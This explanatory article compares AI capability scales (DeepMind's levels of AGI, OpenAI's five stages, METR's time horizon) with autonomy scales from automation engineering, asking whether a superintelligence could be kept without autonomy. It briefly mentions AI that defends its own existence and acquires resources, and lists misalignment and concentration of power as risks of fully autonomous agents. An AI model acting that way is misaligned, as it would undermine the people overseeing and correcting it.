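# Levels of AI capability and superintelligence without autonomy

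## What do capability and autonomy mean when said of an AI system?

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when someone tests it, and its autonomy is how far it acts without human involvement. People who discuss very advanced AI often assume that the two rise together, so that a machine smarter than any person would also act without human involvement.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) graded AI systems on five levels of capability and rated autonomy on a separate scale. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They concluded that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", since people might build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously. This idea is much more contentious at the top of their scale,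 where a system outperforms every human, since it means that even that system could act only when, and as far as, people let it. How plausible this sounds depends heavily on how one defines "capability" and "autonomy".

### The basic terms

A claim about capability concerns what a system could do, and it remains true even when nobody lets the system do it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a philosophical paper, uses the example that GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, can pass the bar exam. The paper distinguishes generic claims like this one, or "Jian can hit a home run", from specific claims about a particular moment, such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". A batter sitting on the bench keeps the generic ability, although the specific claim is then false. Likewise, an AI system under tight limits keeps its generic capabilities even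 when it cannot use them. People can easily shift between the two senses when they discuss what an AI system "can" do.

Performance is how well a system does a task compared with skilled humans. Morris and colleagues express it in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of people literate and fluent in English. Stockfish, a chess program, is in their top band because it outperforms all human players. A system can also do better in tests than in use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle, but thought it might be only competent in practice because most users found it too hard to write good prompts.

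Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Stockfish has almost no generality, while the early ChatGPT had a lot but performed at a much lower level. It could attempt essays, code, arithmetic and travel plans, but did many of them no better than an unskilled person.

Superintelligence combines the two extremes, as a general system that outperforms all humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues had no real example for that cell of their table, but a system would qualify if it surpassed the best mathematician, translator and trial lawyer at their own work, and did the same across most other mental work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a slightly more demanding definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually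 all domains of interest. Both definitions are based only on performance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), by contrast, includes "autonomous self-improvements" in its definition. This makes a superintelligence without autonomy a contradiction in terms, but only as a matter of vocabulary, since someone could still build the same system and give it another name.

Affordances are a system's means of acting, such as tools, network access, credentials and money. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, lists them separately from a system's "absolute capabilities", the full set of behaviors it could exhibit. For example, a language model without an email account may be able to write a convincing fraudulent message, but it cannot send it. Giving it an account lets it send the message without changing the model itself.

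Agency is the hardest of these words to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no standard definition even of "agent". Broadly, agency means forming goals and pursuing them through action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They count any impetus for action as an intention, so they don't have to settle whether machines truly intend anything. By their definition, an AI agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents has more agency than one that can only call a calculator.

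They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The calculator agent may be highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day and processes many sums unsupervised. A far more capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### Capability and autonomy in ordinary software

Familiar programs already fill all four combinations of high and low capability with high and low autonomy.

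| | Acts only when a person asks | Runs with nobody involved |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | A chess engine that shows its best move to someone studying a game | The same engine, connected to an online account and playing strangers overnight |
| **Low capability** | A static database that returns a record on request | A scheduled program that sends the same reminder every morning |

The same engine appears in two cells of the top row. In one, a person has connected it to an account with a script that accepts challenges and plays the moves. This gives the engine an affordance, and the person no longer takes part in the process. The engine's playing strength is the same in both cells.

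Some uses of modern AI also resemble the bottom right cell. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, made by customers' agents running on the company's Claude models. Claude scored each call for autonomy from 1 to 10. Calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, while calls that retrieved patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2. These scores are imprecise because a model produced them and the researchers had limited information about the systems around each call. But Claude models did all of this work, and its autonomy still ranged widely, with some of the simplest tasks scoring near the top.

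Not everyone would accept the reminder program as an example. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scores systems from 0 to 5 for self-direction and puts a scheduled reminder at level 2 because it appears autonomous but follows a fixed rule. To test for the higher levels of activity during idle periods, he proposes removing every trigger, including the clock schedule and any event in the environment, and seeing whether the system still does anything. The reminder program would do nothing. It has almost no autonomy in the sense of self-direction, but plenty in the sense of running without human involvement. The second sense is more useful for asking what people permit a system to do.

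A more serious limit of the table is that chess is a single task. An engine that can only play chess couldn't use an email account, so its owner gives up very little by withholding one. These examples show that capability and autonomy are different properties, but not that people could withhold autonomy from a system that was better than they are at nearly everything.

### The ability to work unaided and the freedom to do so

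People who use "autonomy" to mean "without human involvement" still define it in two different ways. Lassiter and Bent describe it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which a tester can discover. Feng and colleagues describe it as a matter of design, which a developer chooses. Suppose a model could run a month-long project alone, but its operator requires a human to consent before it takes a given action. The model is highly autonomous by the first definition and barely autonomous by the second.

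It is clearer to count a system's capacity for autonomous work as a capability, like skill at chess or translation, and to use "autonomy" only for how far the system actually acts without people, given its design and permissions.

The best-known measure of capacity for autonomy comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Anthropic compared one such estimate with its own usage data. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median turn (the time from when Claude starts work until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the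 gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in use.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. The difference between five hours and 42 minutes is therefore not a measure of unused autonomy. METR's five hours is the time a person would take, while the model may run for much less. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in Claude Code the model stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

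The trend over time is better evidence. Claude's longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, and the rise was smooth across the releases of new models. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, one would expect a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of users was growing fast and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January.

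Claude Code's settings show more directly how much permission users give it. By default, users must approve each action by hand, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. That share can change without any change to the model. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so fewer approvals did not simply mean less supervision.

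Presgraves makes a further distinction within capacity, between how much a system can accomplish once somebody has told it to act on its own, which he calls "directed" autonomy, and whether it would start anything without being told to. He argues that a time horizon measures only the first. He rated ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Pro, at 1.57 out of 5 while in use and 0.86 while idle, and attributed the low scores to the product, which is reactive even though the model inside it is highly capable. These scores need caution because he was the only rater and judged every system but one from documentation and product behavior. The exception, which scored far higher than the others, was a companion system that he develops himself, as he discloses. The distinction doesn't depend on the scores, since a model could be able to work alone for weeks, have full permission to do so, and still sit idle until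 someone typed a request.

### Two ways of defining AGI

Much of the dispute about whether advanced AI must be autonomous goes back to the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes autonomy part of the definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularize the term, leaves autonomy out. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he uses the term for a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps others. His definition doesn't specify who starts the machine or who approves its actions. In a later interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he described an early form of AGI as an artificial agent, but he still defined it by the cognitive tasks it could handle.

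Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly separate capability from autonomy. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They list "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a different type of system that might arrive before or after AGI.

The definitions differ on how to classify a system that is able to act but lacks permission. Suppose a company builds a system that does most paid work better than people in every test, but requires human approval for each action. By Legg's definition the system is an AGI, because it can do the tasks. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, hold that demonstrating the required performance is enough. They argue that the definition should not require deployment, since that would bring in legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated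 to what the machine can do.

Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on what "highly autonomous" means. If it refers to the freedom that people have granted the system, the system is not an AGI, but it would become one as soon as somebody switched off the approvals, with no change to the model. That is awkward for a term that is supposed to mark a technical milestone, and anyone using this reading to watch for AGI would overlook a system one setting away from it. The reading is less odd for someone who cares mainly about economic effects, because a system that needs approval at every step will probably replace fewer workers. If "highly autonomous" refers instead to the capacity for autonomous work, the system qualifies and the disagreement with Legg over this case disappears.

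The charter does not settle which reading is right. Morris and colleagues criticize its economic criterion, partly because a system has to be in use before it yields any economic value. Yet they also match OpenAI's threshold to the fourth of their own five capability levels, which in effect treats it as a measure of capability. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and leaves autonomy out, so the system that waits for approval can count as AGI under one of the company's definitions and not the other. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026 without defining AGI.

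Even definitions based only on capability involve some autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning, the ability to devise a sequence of actions toward a goal, among the abilities that an AGI needs. Morris and colleagues want tests of whether a system can learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. A system that surpassed every human at tasks like these could presumably work alone for long stretches if people let it. "Superintelligence without autonomy" therefore has to mean a superintelligence that could work alone but whose designers or operators do not give it the means or the permission to do so.

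## How do five-level scales of AI capability work?

The two best-known scales of AI capability both have five levels. A team at Google DeepMind published one in 2023 and has since revised it, and OpenAI showed the other to its employees in 2024. The DeepMind scale measures capability separately from autonomy, while OpenAI's includes the ability to act as one of its levels.

### The Google DeepMind scale

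Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. One is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it works, so an AGI need not think like a person or be conscious. Another is to consider performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGIs because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough, however wide its range.

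Five-level scales of AI capability require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but no physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, for example learning a new skill or noticing the limits of one's knowledge. A robot body would add to a system's generality, but a system can be an AGI without one. A system can also qualify by demonstrating an ability, without being deployed. Tests should use tasks people value in real life, even when these are harder to score than a standard benchmark. The scales use a series of levels instead of a single threshold, like the levels of driving automation for cars.

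The scale itself is a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
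| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso". Level 0 is a baseline without AI, so a marketplace for human labor appears there as a "general" system. Lassiter and Bent report that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that having only two columns treats generality as all or nothing.

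A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive work, but it could be superhuman at some of it. In 2023 Morris and colleagues thought the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level. They rated the models Emerging overall because they fell short on most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They consider Competent AGI the best match for most earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's.

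Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled person, while Levels 2 to 4 compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. The Emerging band is very wide for a task like translation from Japanese, because an unskilled person can't translate at all and the Level 2 comparison group knows the language.

Level 5, the top level, has no upper limit, so it includes both a system that narrowly beats the best human at each task and one far beyond any human. Morris and colleagues suggest that a Level 5 system might also do things that no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Legg and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the original scale, contributed to that report. A claim that people could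 withhold autonomy from "a superintelligence" therefore covers a wide range of systems, and it is presumably easier to believe about the least capable of them.

### How one system can get three ratings

Morris and colleagues do not supply a test with their table. They leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as the metacognitive ones, are mandatory. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent.

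An invented system shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose that testers give it ten tasks and get the following scores.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematical problems | 99.5 | Exceptional |
| Programming | 97 | Expert |
| Translation | 95 | Expert |
| Legal research | 93 | Expert |
| Essay writing | 92 | Expert |
| Medical diagnosis | 91 | Expert |
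| Reading charts and diagrams | 70 | Competent |
| Planning a project | 55 | Competent |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 30 | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 | Emerging |

Suppose also that the system's overall rating is the highest level it reaches on a fixed share of the tasks. It reaches Expert or better on six tasks and Competent or better on eight. Its rating then depends on the share chosen and on whether the test includes the last two tasks, which are metacognitive.

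| Share of tasks required | Rating on all ten tasks | Rating without the last two |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Expert | Expert |
| 75% | Competent | Expert |
| 90% | Emerging | Competent |

The same scores can support three ratings, depending on the testers' rules. If a system must reach a level on at least two-thirds of the tasks, this one is Competent, because it reaches Expert on only six out of ten. If it must also pass the metacognitive tasks, it is Emerging, whatever share of the tasks the testers require. The way they divide up the tasks can also change the result. If they split programming into three languages and the system scores 97 on each, it reaches Expert on eight tasks out of twelve, so the two-thirds rule now rates it Expert even though it has not improved at anything.

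Real models are uneven in this way too, and researchers call them "jagged". Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (model score − human average) / human standard deviation

Extreme z-scores are capped, for instance at 3 and −3, so that one very superhuman skill doesn't dominate the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks, so a model that is equally good or equally bad at everything gets zero.

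One worked example compares two Google models on two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. That is a z-score of 1.99, or about the top 3% of the human experts. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02, or about the bottom 16%. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, so it scored higher on both tasks and performed more evenly across them.

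If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 3 Pro's results correspond to roughly the 99th and 68th percentiles. By the thresholds of the 2023 table, its weaker skill had moved from Emerging to Competent in one generation. These results are very weak evidence of its general level, since Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the two tasks only as an illustration, and only one of the comparison groups consisted of experts.

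*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) begins to supply the missing test. Morris, Dafoe and Legg, who worked on the scale, also contributed to this paper. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions), and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The paper calls for private test questions that a system cannot have seen in training and an independent check of the results, which are reported as a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty would be described as having significant weaknesses, so the invented system above would probably fall into that group despite its mathematics.

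Burnell and colleagues also propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whereas the 2023 scale used adults who had the relevant skill. The new standard is much easier to meet on specialized work, since a mediocre programmer is better at programming than most people with a high-school diploma. A system could therefore beat the median on the new test without being Competent on the old scale.

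### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented its own scale to employees at a meeting in July 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward "Human-Level" Problem Solving* (2024), the company meant to track its progress toward software that could outperform humans, and planned to share the levels with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed them from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

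1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at the first stage and close to the second. Press accounts at the time described an agent as a system that could act on a user's behalf for several days.

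The Google DeepMind paper has a separate table for autonomy, and the third stage of OpenAI's scale consists of taking actions. Axios remarked that neither scale refers to the possibility that AI might become autonomous, which is mistaken about DeepMind's and hard to accept for OpenAI's.

This makes the scale hard to apply to a system that people keep from acting. A model that designs new drugs and proves new theorems on request, but has no tools or accounts and can only reply, fits the description of an innovator. Whether it has passed the agent stage depends on what "can take actions" means, and that phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "highly autonomous" in the company's charter. The model may well qualify if the phrase covers what it could do with the right tools. If the phrase covers only what people have set the model up to do, the model stays at the second stage however capable it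 becomes, and a superintelligence without autonomy has no clear place on the scale.

It is also doubtful that the stages form a sequence. They look more like five kinds of system, or five uses of AI, than five amounts of one quantity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has aided invention but cannot hold a conversation. A group of fairly simple programs could perhaps run a small delivery firm, and so do the work of an organization, without inventing anything or reasoning at a high level. Some human agents reason poorly. The definitions do not guarantee that a developer will reach the stages in order, and a system could meet the fifth definition without meeting the fourth.

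The order makes some sense as a product plan, because conversation, reasoning and tool use each made the next product easier to build, but that does not make the scale a way to measure capability. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, and readers cannot tell from the names of the five levels. Axios added that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

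Other scales build autonomy in more deeply. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticizes the laboratories' ladders as descriptive and proposes numerical thresholds instead. He scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including generality, planning and memory, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean. One axis is autonomy, measured by how many actions a system takes without interruption. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a zero on any axis makes the total zero. A superintelligent system that had to stop for approval after every action could therefore score zero overall. This is reasonable for Chojecki's aim of measuring how much work people can delegate to a system, but it makes the total a poor measure of what the system can do.

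### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a system could work unaided, which neither five-level scale does. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model try the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the people needed, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A model that completed nearly every five-minute task, half of the four-hour tasks and almost none of the two-day tasks would have a horizon of four hours.

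METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last estimate well within the tests' range is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for its successor at the frontier, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

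So the best measure of the capacity for autonomous work does not go high enough to measure the best models. This is a limit of the tests and does not suggest that the models have stopped improving.

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, using a fairly narrow set of tasks. It doesn't translate into a level on the DeepMind scale, because those thresholds are based on how many people a system outperforms. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that someone could safely leave it to work alone for 16 hours. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter for the same model.

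### Where the best systems of late 2026 fall

Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the paper on the DeepMind scale still describes the field as having reached Emerging AGI but not Competent AGI. He adds that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in an interview for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI, which would include feats like new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

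Newer papers by the same people do not rate anyone's system. The profiles in Burnell and colleagues are all hypothetical. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and with finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, but they describe human-level AGI as something that may come within the next decade or less. Under the wording of OpenAI's scale, such work seems to put current systems at the fourth stage, since they clearly aid invention.

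Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived by any reasonable criteria. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they take general intelligence to require breadth and depth, but not perfection or universality. This is fairly close to the principles of Morris and colleagues, so the two groups mostly disagree about how much breadth and depth is enough.

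Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published after the release of GPT-6 Astra, uses "competent" in a different sense from Level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, has its own scale, with stages for competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent AI. Its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues require the level of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and have no requirement about supervision. Forrester's second stage, "independent", also has the same problem as OpenAI's third.

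Hendrycks and colleagues score AI models on ten areas of mental ability, each worth 10% of the total. In 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with the worst deficits in long-term memory storage. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores are now more useful as evidence of the pace of progress than as a current rating.

Some of the evidence against AGI has become outdated even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In spring 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages what it remembers. With another harness that used features OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9%. The Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

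The gap between those two scores is a problem for every scale. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its tools, because companies rarely disclose the components and users get the whole system. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on what developers have added to it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A rating can also mix capability with affordances. If an operator removes a system's tools for safety and testers then examine what is left, the system may seem less capable than before.

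Emerging is probably too low a rating for the best current systems if one looks only at mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It is harder to tell whether they are Competent across most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and several of these abilities are the ones that most interest Morris and colleagues. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest, launched by Google, to build better tests. Until such tests exist, a confident rating on the DeepMind scale, whether high or low, involves a lot of guesswork.

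### Why nobody agrees on a rating

Better tests would help, but they might not end the dispute. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) assessed how well each of the main definitions of AGI could settle a public argument about whether AGI had arrived. He sorted the definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. He then rated each low, partial or high on whether it supplies a usable test, demands breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the comparison group and keeps its rule stable over time. He also recorded who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict and who may change the rules.

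He applied them to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts are based on sources from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Main example | Explicit about autonomy? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Popular arguments that AGI is here | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
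| Replacing human labor | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Undetermined |
| Position on a graded scale | Morris and colleagues | High | No, the systems are Emerging |
| Matching the full range of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | The ARC-AGI puzzles | Partial | No |

The claim holds under one family of definitions, in which the person making the claim also chooses the tasks. Aguilera Briones argues that it sounds convincing because it uses the "well-educated adult" from the demanding definition of Hendrycks and colleagues but leaves out their requirement that a system match that adult in all areas. He concludes that people have to agree on a definition before more evidence about the systems can settle the claim, not that the claim is false.

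This seems right, although the scores deserve less weight. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and he says nobody has independently validated the results. His score of only "partial" for OpenAI's charter on autonomy looks odd. He gives it because the charter's position is supposedly unstated, but its definition opens with the words "highly autonomous". The score is defensible only because the meaning of those words is unclear. The last row is also out of date because it relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Astra's results on the newer set make that figure a poor guide to current systems.

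The marks for autonomy are more useful. Only the DeepMind scale got "high", because it grades autonomy separately. The other four don't make clear whether a powerful system that waits for instructions should be rated lower for waiting.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would drop the term "AGI". She argues that it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. Since then, people who use the term have often meant quite different systems. Dropping it would remove some confusion. But investors, regulators and the companies themselves would still want to know how capable a given system is, and no independent body has the authority to tell them. Google DeepMind, which wrote the most careful of the scales, also builds some of the systems it would be used to rate.

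## How can autonomy be graded separately from capability?

Engineers graded automation decades before anyone proposed levels of AGI. Their scales describe how a person and a machine divide a task, and the newer scales of AI autonomy borrow a lot from them. All of these scales are meant to rate something other than the machine's capability, although some do this much better than others.

### Scales for undersea robots and cars

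Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. With the equipment of that period, an operator could program a robot arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, start the sequence with one button, and take over at any moment by pulling on a control stick. The computer ran the arm for a short time, but a person chose the task.

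Sheridan and Verplank graded the division of work between human and computer on a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a later version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At Level 1 the human does everything. At Level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at Level 3 it narrows them down to a few, and at Level 4 it recommends one. At Level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at Level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the recommendation before acting. From Level 7 upward it acts without waiting for the human. It always informs the human afterwards at Level 7, only on request at Level 8, and only if it decides to at Level 9. At Level 10 it ignores the human.

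These levels don't depend on how good the computer's choices are. A program that recommends a terrible chess move and one that recommends the best possible move are both at Level 4.

Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished between gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different level. A hospital could automate the analysis of scans almost completely and still leave treatment to its doctors, but a single number for the whole system would hide this difference. A superintelligence without autonomy would similarly need highly automated analysis and little or no automated action.

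SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of automation for cars in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is ordinary driving. At Level 1, a single automated function, such as cruise control, assists the driver. A Level 2 system combines several functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver in those conditions, and a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

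An SAE level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. The level also depends on what the design expects of the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver. SAE Update's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), starts with what the human in the driver's seat has to do.

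This question doesn't separate Levels 4 and 5, since nobody has to drive at either. They differ only in where and when the car can drive. If engineers taught a Level 4 taxi to handle every road in all weather, it would become a Level 5 taxi, though its passengers would do nothing differently. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 therefore measures capability. Autonomy and capability are easier to separate at the lower levels, because the levels indicate the minimum a system can do, not the maximum, according to an older SAE summary, *automated driving*.

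Both scales run along a single line, so more automation appears to mean less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputed this in 2020. As Morris and colleagues describe his view, a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject, decides when to shoot and can override the settings.

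The camera is an easy case because the photographer can judge the result at a glance. A person who must approve a thousand-page engineering plan has the same formal power to reject it, but probably much less control. Shneiderman's point still matters for very capable systems because we can't infer how much control people have from how much work the machine does.

### The six levels of Morris and colleagues

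Morris and colleagues wanted a scale based on how people and AI work together. They thought the earlier scales focused too heavily on how much control a designer gives the computer. For each way of working together, their table also lists the capability level that makes it possible or likely and the risks it brings.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that unlocks it | Risks introduced |
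|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching on paper | None | None beyond existing ones |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker, search engine | Possible with Emerging narrow AI, likely with Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human invokes it | Summarizing documents, generating code | Possible with Competent narrow AI, likely with Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
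| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Possible with Emerging AGI, likely with Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible with Exceptional narrow AI, likely with Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
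| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet unlocked in 2023) | Likely with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A narrow system usually needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same way of working, because general systems are uneven and an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at the particular task. The name of the top level can also mislead, since most products that companies now sell as "agents" are not fully autonomous, as Lassiter and Bent point out.

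The central claim is that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Designers and users choose among the available levels, and they need not choose the highest. If U(c) is the highest autonomy level that capability c unlocks, the level a that people choose can be anything in the range

0 ≤ a ≤ U(c)

For a superintelligence, U(c) is 5, but people could still use it as a tool or a consultant, or not use it at all. Morris and colleagues give the example of fully self-driving cars. Even when such cars are widely available, people may want one with no automation to teach a new driver, hold a driving test, enjoy driving, or cope with weather in which the sensors fail.

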